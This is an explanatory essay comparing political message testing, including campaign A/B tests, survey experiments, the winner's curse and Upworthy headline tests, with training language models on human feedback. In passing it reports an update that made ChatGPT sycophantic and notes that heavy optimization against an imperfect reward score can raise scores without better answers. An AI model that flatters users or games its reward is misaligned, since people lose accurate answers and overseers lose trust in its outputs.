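# Message testing as a precedent for AI systems that optimize public persuasion

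## What message testing is and how it resembles training a language model

Message testing means writing several versions of a message, showing each one to a random group of people, and keeping the version that scores best on a chosen measure. Political campaigns use it for advertisements and fundraising emails, and companies and publishers use it for web pages and headlines. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a related procedure to shape how their models write. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those that scored well.

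Campaigns have run message tests online for nearly two decades, and researchers have asked whether the tests work and how they affect messages and the public. How much of this research applies to language models depends on how closely the steps of message testing match the steps of training a model.

### The five steps

A message test is one step in a longer process of writing variants, testing them, selecting among them by some measure, matching messages to audiences, releasing the winners, and learning from the response. Suppose a citizens' group wants a city to pass a small tax to keep its libraries open in the evenings. The group drafts three versions of an appeal. One describes children doing homework in the reading room, one points out that the tax would cost less per month than a cup of coffee, and one warns that the city is about to lock the doors.

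The group then tests the versions in a survey experiment. It recruits 20,000 residents online and randomly assigns them to four sets of 5,000. Three sets each read a different version. The fourth, the control group, reads a notice about recycling, a placebo that should not affect how they vote. Everyone then answers the same question about how they intend to vote. Suppose 50% of the control group intend to vote yes, compared with 51% of those who read about homework, 53% of those who read about the cost and 49% of those who read the warning. A message's persuasive effect is the gap between its readers and the control group in percentage points, so the measured effects here are plus one, plus three and minus one. With 5,000 people in each set, chance alone will often produce a gap of one point but rarely a gap of more than two, so only the message about cost clearly had an effect.

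The group could also test on the live public. In an A/B test, an organization shows each real user a randomly chosen version and records what they do. MIT Technology Review called such tests "statistical horse races". The group runs its three versions as online ads, and the warning about locked doors draws twice as many clicks as either of the others. Clicks are a form of engagement, which covers observable reactions such as likes, shares, replies, time spent and return visits. Finally, the group asks a few dozen people around a table which version they like, and they choose the one about children and their homework.

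Every version has now won something. The group still has to select, and its choice of measure settles which message the city will see.

For the fourth step, the group needs an audience model, which uses statistics or simulation to predict who will respond to which message. The model might combine the voter roll with the survey answers and predict that parents will respond to the homework version and homeowners to the one about cost. Sending parents and homeowners different versions based on such data is called microtargeting. The group then buys its ads, watches the response, drafts new variants of the messages that did well, and starts again.

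### From focus groups to routine testing

Politicians researched their wording long before they could run randomized tests. Craig Ruff, a policy consultant, told Michigan Public (2011) that focus groups, which are small guided discussions with members of the public, had made political word choice "more of a science than an art". But a focus group has no control group, and it records what people say about a message when strangers are listening.

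The web made randomizing easy. In December 2007, Barack Obama's first presidential campaign tested all 24 combinations of four buttons and six images or videos on the opening page of its website. *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010), by the campaign's director of analytics, reports that 310,382 visitors each saw one combination at random. The best combination, a family photograph with a "Learn More" button, got 11.6% of visitors to sign up, compared with 8.26% for the original page. The staff had favored a video, but every video did worse than every image. The $60 million in the title is less reliable than the sign-up rates, because Siroker, who was by then selling testing software, assumed that the improvement lasted the whole campaign and that each extra email address brought in an average of $21.

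Obama's 2012 campaign applied the method to email. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), it often tried as many as 18 variations before sending the winner to tens of millions of subscribers. The subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and raised more than $2.6 million. Harvard Gazette reported that an analyst forecast $545,000 for a losing line, "Thankful every day". Staff members bet on the outcomes and did badly, which persuaded them to keep testing. They also found that a winning style became less effective after a while, so they had to test again.

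Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran the same loop on Facebook at a far larger scale. Anchorage Daily News' *Trump campaign's embrace of Facebook shows company's growing reach in elections* (2017) describes days that began with about 20,000 ad variations and typically ended with 40,000 to 60,000. On the day of the final debate, the campaign reached 175,000. Staff swapped pictures and captions as results came in. Teams of ad buyers competed to turn users into donors, and the winners got more money to spend. These counts seem to include every combination of message, image and audience segment, so they overstate the number of distinct messages.

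*Trump's campaign said it was better at Facebook. Facebook agrees* (2018), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, describes an internal Facebook paper whose author counted 5.9 million versions of Trump's ads over the campaign and 66,000 of Hillary Clinton's. More than a quarter of Trump's ad spending used outside voter files and a Facebook tool for finding people who resembled those on file. (Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the center of a scandal over Facebook users' data, worked for the same campaign.) The paper is good evidence of how much the Trump campaign tested, but not of how many votes the testing won.

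Those campaigns mostly counted clicks, sign-ups and donations. Survey experiments, which measure opinion, became common later. Future Forward, a large political committee that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, built its advertising around them. In June 2025, the two committees that run Democratic campaigns for Congress, the DCCC and DSCC, published *Republicans' Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026*, a joint memo on 63 messages about a Republican budget bill. The analytics firm Blue Rose Research had tested the messages on online panels, collecting 19,636 responses, and scored each by how much it raised disapproval of Trump and congressional Republicans.

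A year later, for *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages on 5,474 people between May 1 and May 4 and sent out the results on May 5. Many of the messages were posts that Democratic politicians had already published on X, so the firm had little writing to do. This time it scored messages by how much they moved people toward a Democratic candidate. The best message, on what the war with Iran was adding to gas and grocery bills, ranked in the 91st percentile of messages the firm had tested on all subjects, while one built on the phrase "Iran war tax" ranked in the 41st. The firm advised Democrats to use any message above the 50th percentile. It published ranks but not percentage-point changes, so readers could not tell how much even the best message had moved people.

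On August 5, 2026, Trump's political advisers briefed Republican senators on their own message testing, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump team tells GOP to lean in on health care* (2026). An attack on health insurers' profits and claim denials gave Republicans a 46-point advantage, while the party's voter-ID bill, a favorite of Trump's, gave them a 14-point advantage. Axios did not report whether the pollsters had assigned messages to voters at random, so this may have been an opinion poll about messages rather than a strict message test.

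By then, outsiders assumed that campaigns tested their messages. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group opposed to large technology companies, counted more than 130 Democratic campaigns running ads about tech accountability. It treated the number as proof that the theme wins votes. Its argument was that campaigns test messages before they buy ads. This is an inference from what campaigns usually do, and the group wanted that conclusion.

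### Training a language model on people's judgments

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. At that stage it continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, an untuned model, named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

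That further training is called post-training. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they also reward correct answers directly. Between these two steps, the model learns from what people prefer, and this is the part that resembles message testing. Lambert associates it mainly with style, including tone, warmth and format, which is hard to write down as rules.

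Training a language model on human feedback begins with preference data. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one, or gives a single answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The method is practical because judging an answer is much easier than writing one. However, a comparison only shows which answer the person thought was better, and both may be wrong.

Training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual design, the prediction depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that about 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. *C2* (2026), a paper on building better reward models, describes them as "learned proxies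 for human preferences".

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, because optimizing heavily for an imperfect score can raise the score without improving the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

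*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors and trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had captured only the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. They also noted that the cycle can repeat, with people judging the improved model's answers and a new reward model learning from those judgments.

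Developers have since added other ways to judge answers. Some score them against written rubrics, and some have another model compare them. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance of human and machine judgments behind the latest models. Developers also use judgments from users. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the company combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the candidate model to a small number of users and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

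Most of this process is slow. Lambert describes buying preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. The makers of the programming tool Cursor shortened the cycle to hours by learning directly from users. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the principle with a simplified reward for a model that suggests code. The model receives 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and zero when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so making a suggestion is better than making none only when *p* exceeds 0.25. Releasing a new version and collecting users' reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version of Cursor's larger coding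 model as often as every five hours.

### The two pipelines side by side

| | Message testing | Training on people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Staff and consultants, often with a language model's help | The language model |
| Who judges | Survey respondents, or users of a live site | Paid labelers, users, other models |
| What is scored | Opinion, vote intention, clicks, sign-ups, donations | Choices between answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, rubric scores, sometimes usage |
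| How fast the loop runs | Hours for online ads, days for a survey experiment | Usually weeks or months; hours at Cursor |
| Who can see the result | The campaign and its vendors; outsiders get selected memos | The developer; outsiders get the finished model and an occasional account |

The distinction in the first row is already becoming less clear. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to create hundreds of ad variants automatically, and that startups on the Democratic side sell similar tools. Meta has gone further by using data on which ads people clicked to train a model to write ads.

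Outsiders see little of either process. Obama's staff would not discuss their email tests until after the 2012 election, and the press and most voters never saw much of Trump's Facebook advertising in 2016 because each ad went only to its chosen audience. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data along with their methods for collecting it.

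A reward model does roughly the same job as an audience model. Both let the operator estimate how people will respond without asking them. But an audience model estimates how different people will respond, while an ordinary reward model combines its judges' preferences into those of one typical reader.

The larger difference is that message testing selects messages, while RLHF changes the model that writes them. A campaign that tests 21 messages about gas prices ends up with a few good ones, and its writers may pick up some habits but are otherwise unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes in languages other than English, although such requests were very rare in its training data. A trait that judges reward in one kind of answer can therefore appear in answers to questions no judge saw.

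### Engagement, approval and persuasion

In 2011 the Obama White House, unlike the campaign, was not using A/B testing tools on its website. Siroker said in Xconomy's *Hunting HiPPOs* (2011) that governing with technology is very different from campaigning with it, and that one challenge is "figuring out what to optimize for". An operator can optimize a message or a model for three main things: engagement, meaning the reactions people show; approval, meaning their stated or implied liking of what they read; or persuasion, meaning a change in what they think, measured against people who did not see the message. In the library campaign, a different message won on each of these measures.

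The same split may have appeared in real campaigns. In Campaigns & Elections' *The Rise of Scientifically Optimized Creative* (2019), the pollster Patrick Ruffini describes a 2016 Clinton ad that paired Trump's remarks about women with pictures of girls looking into mirrors. Focus groups rated it very highly, but Ruffini had heard that a randomized trial by Democrats found Clinton lost ground among the voters who saw it. The story is second-hand and Ruffini's firm sells randomized ad tests, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

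In these terms, Trump's Facebook operation optimized for engagement, which includes donations and sign-ups because they record what people do. Blue Rose Research optimized for persuasion, and InstructGPT's trainers optimized for approval. Engagement and approval overlap. A thumbs-up is also an observable reaction, and a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code has both used it and, by implication, liked it. Persuasion is easier to distinguish because it can't be measured from clicks or ratings. Measuring it requires asking people what they think and comparing their answers with those of a control group. A developer who collects only ratings and usage data can't tell from them whether a model is changing its users' opinions.

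## How much testing improves a message

Campaigns rarely publish their tests of persuasion, and when they do, they may pick the flattering ones. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by analyzing every test of a candidate video that the company Swayable ran during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Swayable tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns and can share the data with academics. The archive holds 146 experiments on 617 ads from 51 campaigns, with about 500,000 respondents. Four of the paper's eight authors had a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits from any finding that tests are worth buying, but the team registered its analysis plans in advance and made the data public.

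### Small effects and smaller differences

In each experiment, respondents watched either one of the campaign's ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale. The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The researchers measured these effects right after a single viewing, among people who had agreed to take a survey.

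For a campaign deciding whether to test, the average matters less than the differences between ads. If all ads worked equally well, there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them. Measured effects always differ somewhat, because a different random group watches each ad. Hewitt and colleagues therefore estimated how much scatter chance alone would produce and attributed the rest to the ads. What remained had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 points in the lower 2020 races and 0.3 points in the presidential race. (The article's text has 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.)

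These differences are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. The standard deviation was about half the mean across elections and outcomes, so an ad 50% more persuasive than average is not unusual. The estimate is least certain for the down-ballot races in 2020, where the data are consistent with anything from no difference between ads to a standard deviation of 0.85 points.

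### Predicting the winner without a test

A campaign would not need tests if it knew what makes an ad work. Academics and consultants have many theories, such as that attacks work better than praise, that anger persuades people, that ordinary citizens are more convincing than politicians, or that viewers resist an ad that pushes too hard. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the ads on about 30 such traits and checked whether any were associated with larger effects.

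In 39 comparisons between sets of elections, only one trait, pushiness, had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in both sets. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's favorability in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not do reliably more for vote choice. Pushiness was also one of the traits on which raters agreed least.

Within a single set of elections, the traits could look informative. The main ones together accounted for 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018 and 39% in the lower 2020 races, but none in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues dismiss even the higher figures as not meaningful, which seems a little harsh. The bigger problem is that the traits that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in 2020, so a consultant who studied the 2018 ads carefully would have drawn the wrong lessons for 2020. This makes sense if an ad's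 effect depends on its context. Praising a candidate's experience, for example, may work well just after an opponent has attacked it and do little at other times.

Experience seems to give people little ability to predict which messages will work. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the effects, and once the researchers adjusted for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue did no better than other practitioners, so Obama's email staff, who lost their bets on subject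 lines, seem to have been typical.

Some evidence is more favorable to forecasters. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 people to forecast how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and behavioral-science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Seven messages are a small sample for judging forecasters, so the study of 172 messages deserves more weight.

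### The gain from picking the winner

If nobody can predict which ad will work best, a campaign can make several, test them all and air the one with the highest score. The gain depends on the number of ads (*k*), the spread of their true effects (*τ*) and the sampling error of each score (*s*), which shrinks as more people watch each ad.

Suppose the ads' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*, and chance adds independent errors with standard deviation *s*. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(*τ*² + *s*²). On average, the highest-scoring of *k* ads appears to beat the average ad by *m* × √(*τ*² + *s*²), where *m* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This multiplier is 0.56 for two ads, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20.

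Part of this lead is luck. Real differences between ads make up only a fraction *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²) of the variance in the scores, and on average the same fraction of any ad's lead is real. Multiplying the apparent lead by this fraction gives:

true gain = *τ* × *m* × √(*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²))

A perfect test would deliver *τ* × *m*, and the square root is the discount for noise.

If a campaign tests 20 ads whose true effects vary as much as those in the presidential race, the standard deviation of those effects is 0.34 points before rounding. With a sampling error of 0.56 points, the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.66 points, and the winner appears to be about 1.2 points better than the average ad. Only 27% of that lead is real, so the winner's true advantage is about 0.33 points. The average presidential ad had an effect of 0.85 points, so picking the winner still improves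 the effect by nearly 40%.

The ad that scores highest in a test is the best choice, but it is usually less effective than its score suggests. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A test gives a fair estimate for an ad the campaign picked beforehand, but an ad that finishes first out of 20 has usually had good luck as well as merit, so its score will tend to fall if the campaign tests it again.

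The same formula shows what happens when a campaign changes the number of ads or the number of respondents:

| Ads tested | Sampling error per ad (points) | Winner's apparent lead (points) | Winner's true lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 0.33 |
| 20, with four times as many respondents | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 100, sharing the respondents of the second row | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0.22 |

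When more respondents see each ad, the winning ad appears weaker but is actually better. In the last row, the campaign spreads the same respondents over 100 ads. The winner seems to lead by more than three points, but it is worse than the winner of the test with fewer ads.

Getting the error down to 0.56 points takes about 8,000 respondents per ad if the test asks a plain yes-or-no question and opinion is evenly split. Campaigns need fewer if they also ask about things like party and approval of the president, because they can then adjust for differences between people that have nothing to do with the ad. Swayable's presidential tests had roughly 700 viewers per ad, so real scores may well be noisier than in the example. The bell curve is also an assumption, and testing would be more valuable than the formula predicts if a rare ad were far better than the rest. But the winner's curse affects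 any choice based on a noisy score, including when an editor picks a headline by clicks or a developer uses a reward model to pick among AI replies.

### Why testing multiplies the advantage of money

Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns to estimate how much of a media budget should go to testing ads. They gave each campaign between $500,000 and $5 million, and set costs at $15,000 to produce an ad and $2.50 per survey respondent. They assumed that untested advertising would cost $200 per vote won, a figure from earlier research on television ads. Each campaign tested its ads, picked the top scorer and spent the rest of its budget airing it. Campaigns did best by spending 10% to 13% of the budget on making and testing ads when ads varied as much as those in the archive, but by not testing when ads hardly varied.

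A better ad costs no more to air than a worse one, so it makes every dollar spent on airtime more effective. The cost of finding the better ad doesn't depend on how many people see it. In the simulations, testing gained about 1,600 votes for a campaign with $1 million and about 15,200 for one with $5 million. The richer campaign gained nearly ten times as many votes with five times the money, partly because it could also afford larger tests. It paid roughly $125 a vote, compared with about $150 for the other.

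This is why Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. Money has always bought more advertising, and with testing it also buys better advertising. This gives richer campaigns an advantage over poorer opponents, but two equally rich campaigns that both test may cancel each other out, a case the simulations don't cover.

Testing can reduce a small campaign's impact by using money that would have done more good buying ads. In *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, Tappin and Hewitt (2024) ran similar simulations for a vaccination campaign with $105,000 to spend. Testing two messages on 900 people raised the campaign's impact by 4% under their best guesses and lowered it by 2% under pessimistic assumptions. Testing seven messages on 4,500 people raised the impact by 8% under the best guesses and lowered it by 8%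 under the pessimistic assumptions. Like Hewitt and colleagues, they found that the case for testing is stronger when budgets are larger.

### From the survey to the field

Ads have a much smaller effect in a real campaign than in a survey, because people look away from them, forget them and hear from the other side. To match the figure of $200 a vote, Hewitt and colleagues had to divide survey effects by about 100. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* converts an average survey effect of 1.51 points in down-ballot races in 2020 to 0.015 points in the field. If the same ratio applies to presidential ads, the winner of the 20-ad test would beat the average ad by 0.0033 points in the field, or about 33 votes per million viewers.

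The case for testing would still hold despite the shrinkage if every ad's effect shrank by the same proportion. An ad that was 40% better in the survey would then be 40% better on television. The simulations of Senate campaigns depend on this assumption, which Hewitt and colleagues believed nobody had tested. It could be wrong if, for instance, some ads have strong initial effects that fade faster than those of other ads.

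Tappin and Hewitt looked for studies that had tested the same messages in a survey and in the field, and found very few. Their best guess, which they describe as uncertain, was that the two sets of effects correlate at 0.5. If so, the better of two messages in a survey would also be the better one in the field about 66% of the time, and the relative gain in the example above would fall from nearly 40% to about 20%.

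The only public health study they found of this kind compared four text messages about booking a Covid vaccination. Messages with a video did better in the survey but not in the field, where wording that treated the vaccine as the reader's own helped instead. The message with both features came first in the survey and close to first in the field, so a campaign would have chosen well by sending the survey winner, but would have been wrong to conclude from the survey that it should use videos in general. This is weak evidence, because the study had only four messages and noisy results, but it fits the Swayable archive, where picking a particular ad also made more sense than looking for a rule.

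Other field experiments suggest that campaign messages may have little effect for testing to multiply. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most of this evidence concerned mail, phone calls and canvassing, with less on television and online ads. Experiments of this size could not distinguish a true effect as small as 0.015 percentage points from zero, so the result does not rule out that campaigns can gain votes at $200 each.

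Kalla and Broockman found some exceptions. Campaigns persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. In general elections, contacting voters months ahead often had an immediate effect, but it faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when they opposed a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and worked hard to find voters who would care.

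One pollster complained that such experiments deliver too little advertising to show anything, like testing the effect of a single potato chip on someone's health. *The impact of digital advertising on turnout during the 2020 US presidential election* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a much larger amount. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Trump and for Biden. The experiment covered 2 million voters in five battleground states. Acronym left a random group of them out of the program, and the rest received an average of 754 ads each.

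Hundreds of ads per person had no detectable effect on overall turnout. The estimate was a fall of 0.06 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. The researchers could see who voted but not for whom, so they could not tell whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

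### Future Forward and the dispute over 2024

Future Forward, the pro-Harris committee, tested more extensively in 2024 than any campaign in the Swayable archive. The American Prospect reported that the committee and its nonprofits raised $950 million and spent almost all of it on ads and analytics. Future Forward commissioned 655 ads and had Blue Rose Research choose among them using about 10 million surveys. It claimed that the ads it aired had a 35% advantage over those it rejected. Its tests also indicated that purely negative ads barely helped Harris.

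The 35% figure is believable, since choosing the best of 20 presidential ads in the earlier example gave a similar improvement over the average. But if Future Forward calculated it from the same tests that picked the ads, it probably overstates the gain, because some of the chosen ads will have scored well partly by chance. Only a new test of those ads would remove this bias. The gain is also small in absolute terms. If the average ad had an effect of 0.85 points, as in 2020, a 35% improvement would add about 0.3 points in a survey and perhaps 30 votes per million viewers in the field.

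After Harris lost, critics blamed message testing. Jeff Hauser, director of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, argued in The American Prospect that if testing won elections, Future Forward should have been the most successful campaign operation in American history. He also argued that politicians who take their positions from tests can't tell voters a coherent story.

The messaging consultant Anat Shenker-Osorio, in *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, criticizes the tests themselves in more detail. Respondents see a message once, pay attention because the survey makes them, and answer before any opponent has replied. Messages that win under these conditions tend to sound like a reasonable adult making a solid argument, and voters scrolling through their phones may never notice these messages. Shenker-Osorio cites the 2004 attack on John Kerry's military record as an example of what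 tests miss. It tested badly at first and, on this account, worked through repetition.

Shenker-Osorio also argues that campaigns win by deciding what an election is about. "Critical race theory" meant nothing to most Virginians until Republicans made it a theme of the 2021 race for governor. And voters take their cues from friends, family and people like themselves, so a campaign needs lines that its own supporters want to repeat. Tests of the whole electorate, scored by vote choice, aren't designed to find such lines.

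Shenker-Osorio's examples are less convincing than her description of the tests. She chose campaigns that ended in victory, and much else happened in those elections. But she is right that a standard survey experiment can't measure most of what she lists. Such an experiment works by keeping the message away from a randomly assigned control group. If an attack changes what the news covers or what people say to their neighbors, the control group hears it too, and comparing the two groups will miss that part of the effect. There is some evidence on repetition. The Acronym experiment repeated its message hundreds of times with little effect on turnout, but it did not measure vote choice, and it used paid online ads, which are only one of the channels she has in mind.

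Even Swayable accepts part of the criticism. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* criticizes some campaign leaders for using data in 2024 to decide what to stand for, when tests can only help them say it well. It advises candidates to address difficult issues, because the top 10% of ads the company tested were persuasive whatever the topic. The winner's curse weakens this evidence, since the top tenth of scores on any issue would look good by chance even if all the ads were equally effective. Swayable also sells testing to campaigns, so it benefits from advising them to keep testing until a message works.

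Peoples (2026), in *Democrats screwed up so badly in 2024 election that even the autopsy*, describes a 192-page Democratic Party review that faulted Democrats for failing to attack Trump at the necessary scale. That conclusion seems to conflict with Future Forward's tests, but both could be true, since a single negative ad might do little in a survey while months of attacks damage a candidate. The review is weak evidence, however, because Ken Martin, the party chairman who released it, refused to endorse it.

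The same report called one of Trump's ads "very effective". The ad cited Harris's past support for publicly funded gender-affirming surgery for prisoners. Democratic pollsters believed that no reply would work unless Harris changed her position, and she did not. If they were right, better testing of replies would have made no difference, because testing can only help a campaign choose among things its candidate is willing to say.

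Defenders of the Harris campaign answer that its advertising did about as much as advertising can. The States Project's *What Happened* (2024) rejects the idea that tactics lost the election, noting that the national vote swung by 5.9 points while Pennsylvania, where both campaigns concentrated their efforts, moved only 2.9. Rob Flaherty, a deputy manager of the campaign, makes the same comparison in The Bulwark's *Here’s What I Told the DNC Autopsy*. He thinks the campaign was good but started too far behind to recover, and he doubts that any review will find a single decisive cause, because too many things could have affected the result.

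The same caution applies to the defenders' comparison. The contested states differ from the rest of the country in many ways, and voters there also saw rallies, canvassers and Trump's ads. Even if Harris's advertising explains the smaller swing, the comparison is weak evidence about testing, because her campaign would have advertised in the same states without it.

Harris's loss cannot settle the dispute, because testing could have gained her votes even though she lost, and nobody knows how she would have done with the ads Future Forward rejected. To find out whether the messages that do best in surveys also do best outside them, Tappin and Hewitt propose testing a large set of messages in a survey experiment and a field experiment at the same time, then comparing the results.

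## What messages become when the measure is clicks, donations or reactions

Campaigns have relied heavily on clicks, donations and likes, which cost almost nothing to record and start arriving within minutes, whereas a survey experiment costs money for every respondent. *Testing, Testing*, a content analysis of 39 case studies published by political analytics firms, covers 68 A/B tests. Most tested emails or websites, and most aimed to raise money or engagement. The firms published the case studies to attract clients, so the selection reflects which results they thought would appeal to clients.

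A trait that helps messages score well on the chosen measure should become more common in the messages people see. But it may also be common because writers like it, or because audiences would have looked for it anyway. Distinguishing these explanations requires records of the messages that lost in testing, which few organizations release.

### Headlines that win clicks

Upworthy did release its test records. The website launched in 2012, called itself a positive news outlet, and at its peak reached more people than The New York Times. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising few, showed them to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the records of 32,487 of these experiments, which varied the headline, the image or both.

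Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used the archive to test whether negative words attract clicks (*Negativity drives online news consumption*, 2023). They developed their method on a small part of the data and registered their predictions before receiving the rest. After removing tests that did not vary the headline, they had 12,448 experiments on 53,699 headlines, with about 205 million views. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared only headlines for the same story, so a grim subject alone could not explain a difference in clicks.

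In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average headline's click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views.

An effect of this size hardly influences a single test. Suppose two headlines are equally attractive except that one has an extra negative word, and each gets 3,800 views, the average in these data. The extra word raises the click rate by 0.03 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 0.27 points. The more negative headline would get more clicks about 55% of the time. An editor would need roughly a million views of each headline to distinguish the effect from chance.

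Other features of a headline can matter far more than negative words. In one Upworthy test, a headline about a rape at work and a boss's attempt to silence the victim got a click rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for an appeal to readers to give 12 minutes to support the troops. So selection by clicks favors negative words only weakly, and it acts on headlines that editors have already written and shortlisted. The archive still reflects the editors' taste, with positive words slightly more common than negative ones.

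The 2.3% may also partly reflect other differences between headlines, because Upworthy randomized whole headlines, not single words. Headlines with negative words may be more specific or more surprising, and Robertson and colleagues could adjust only for traits they measured, such as length and complexity.

They had also predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks. Sadness did, but fear reduced clicks and the result for anger was inconclusive. An exploratory analysis found higher click rates for some blends of emotions, including outrage. This is weaker evidence that anger attracts clicks than the paper's title might suggest.

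Some harmless headline traits also raise clicks. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues also found that negative emotion words raised clicks in the Upworthy tests, but so did longer headlines and pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they", while "we" lowered them. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) describes research on Upworthy and Washington Post headlines in which short, common words drew more readers.

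All of this depends on Upworthy having assigned headlines at random, and for part of the period it probably did not. A scholar noticed that some experiments had suspiciously unequal numbers of views per headline, and Matias (2024) describes the investigation that followed. The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of a page to cope with heavy traffic. Between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014, the cache seems to have shown all visitors the same headline until the stored copy expired, then shown them all a different one. A headline's score could therefore depend on when people saw it. The problem may affect 22% of the tests.

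The archive's creators alerted the seven teams that had published causal research using the data, and all seven reran their analyses without the suspect tests. No finding changed materially, and Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results. This isn't surprising, since a cache that switches headlines by the clock adds noise but doesn't systematically favor negative words.

In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) checked a wider range of advice about headlines against thousands of Upworthy tests. The wording cues that researchers and consultants recommend did affect clicks, but not always in the direction claimed. Robertson and colleagues, for example, reprint a test of four headlines for a spoof about immigrants and superheroes. The headline that held back the point and ended "I Laughed When I Saw Why" came last, and the winner simply described the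 spoof. Without the test, editors following the standard advice to tease the reader would have chosen a losing headline.

Winning styles may also lose their effect. Stories published later in Upworthy's life got fewer clicks, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers had grown used to the style. Obama's email staff had the same experience with subject lines in 2012. Upworthy's clicks could have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in its audience, but if people click partly because a style is new, publishers have to keep changing their headlines to get the same number of clicks.

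### Fundraising emails

Recipients open only about a fifth of political emails, according to a 2020 Fast Company article carried by the website Deceptive Patterns. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle and counted six tactics that senders used to get people to open them.

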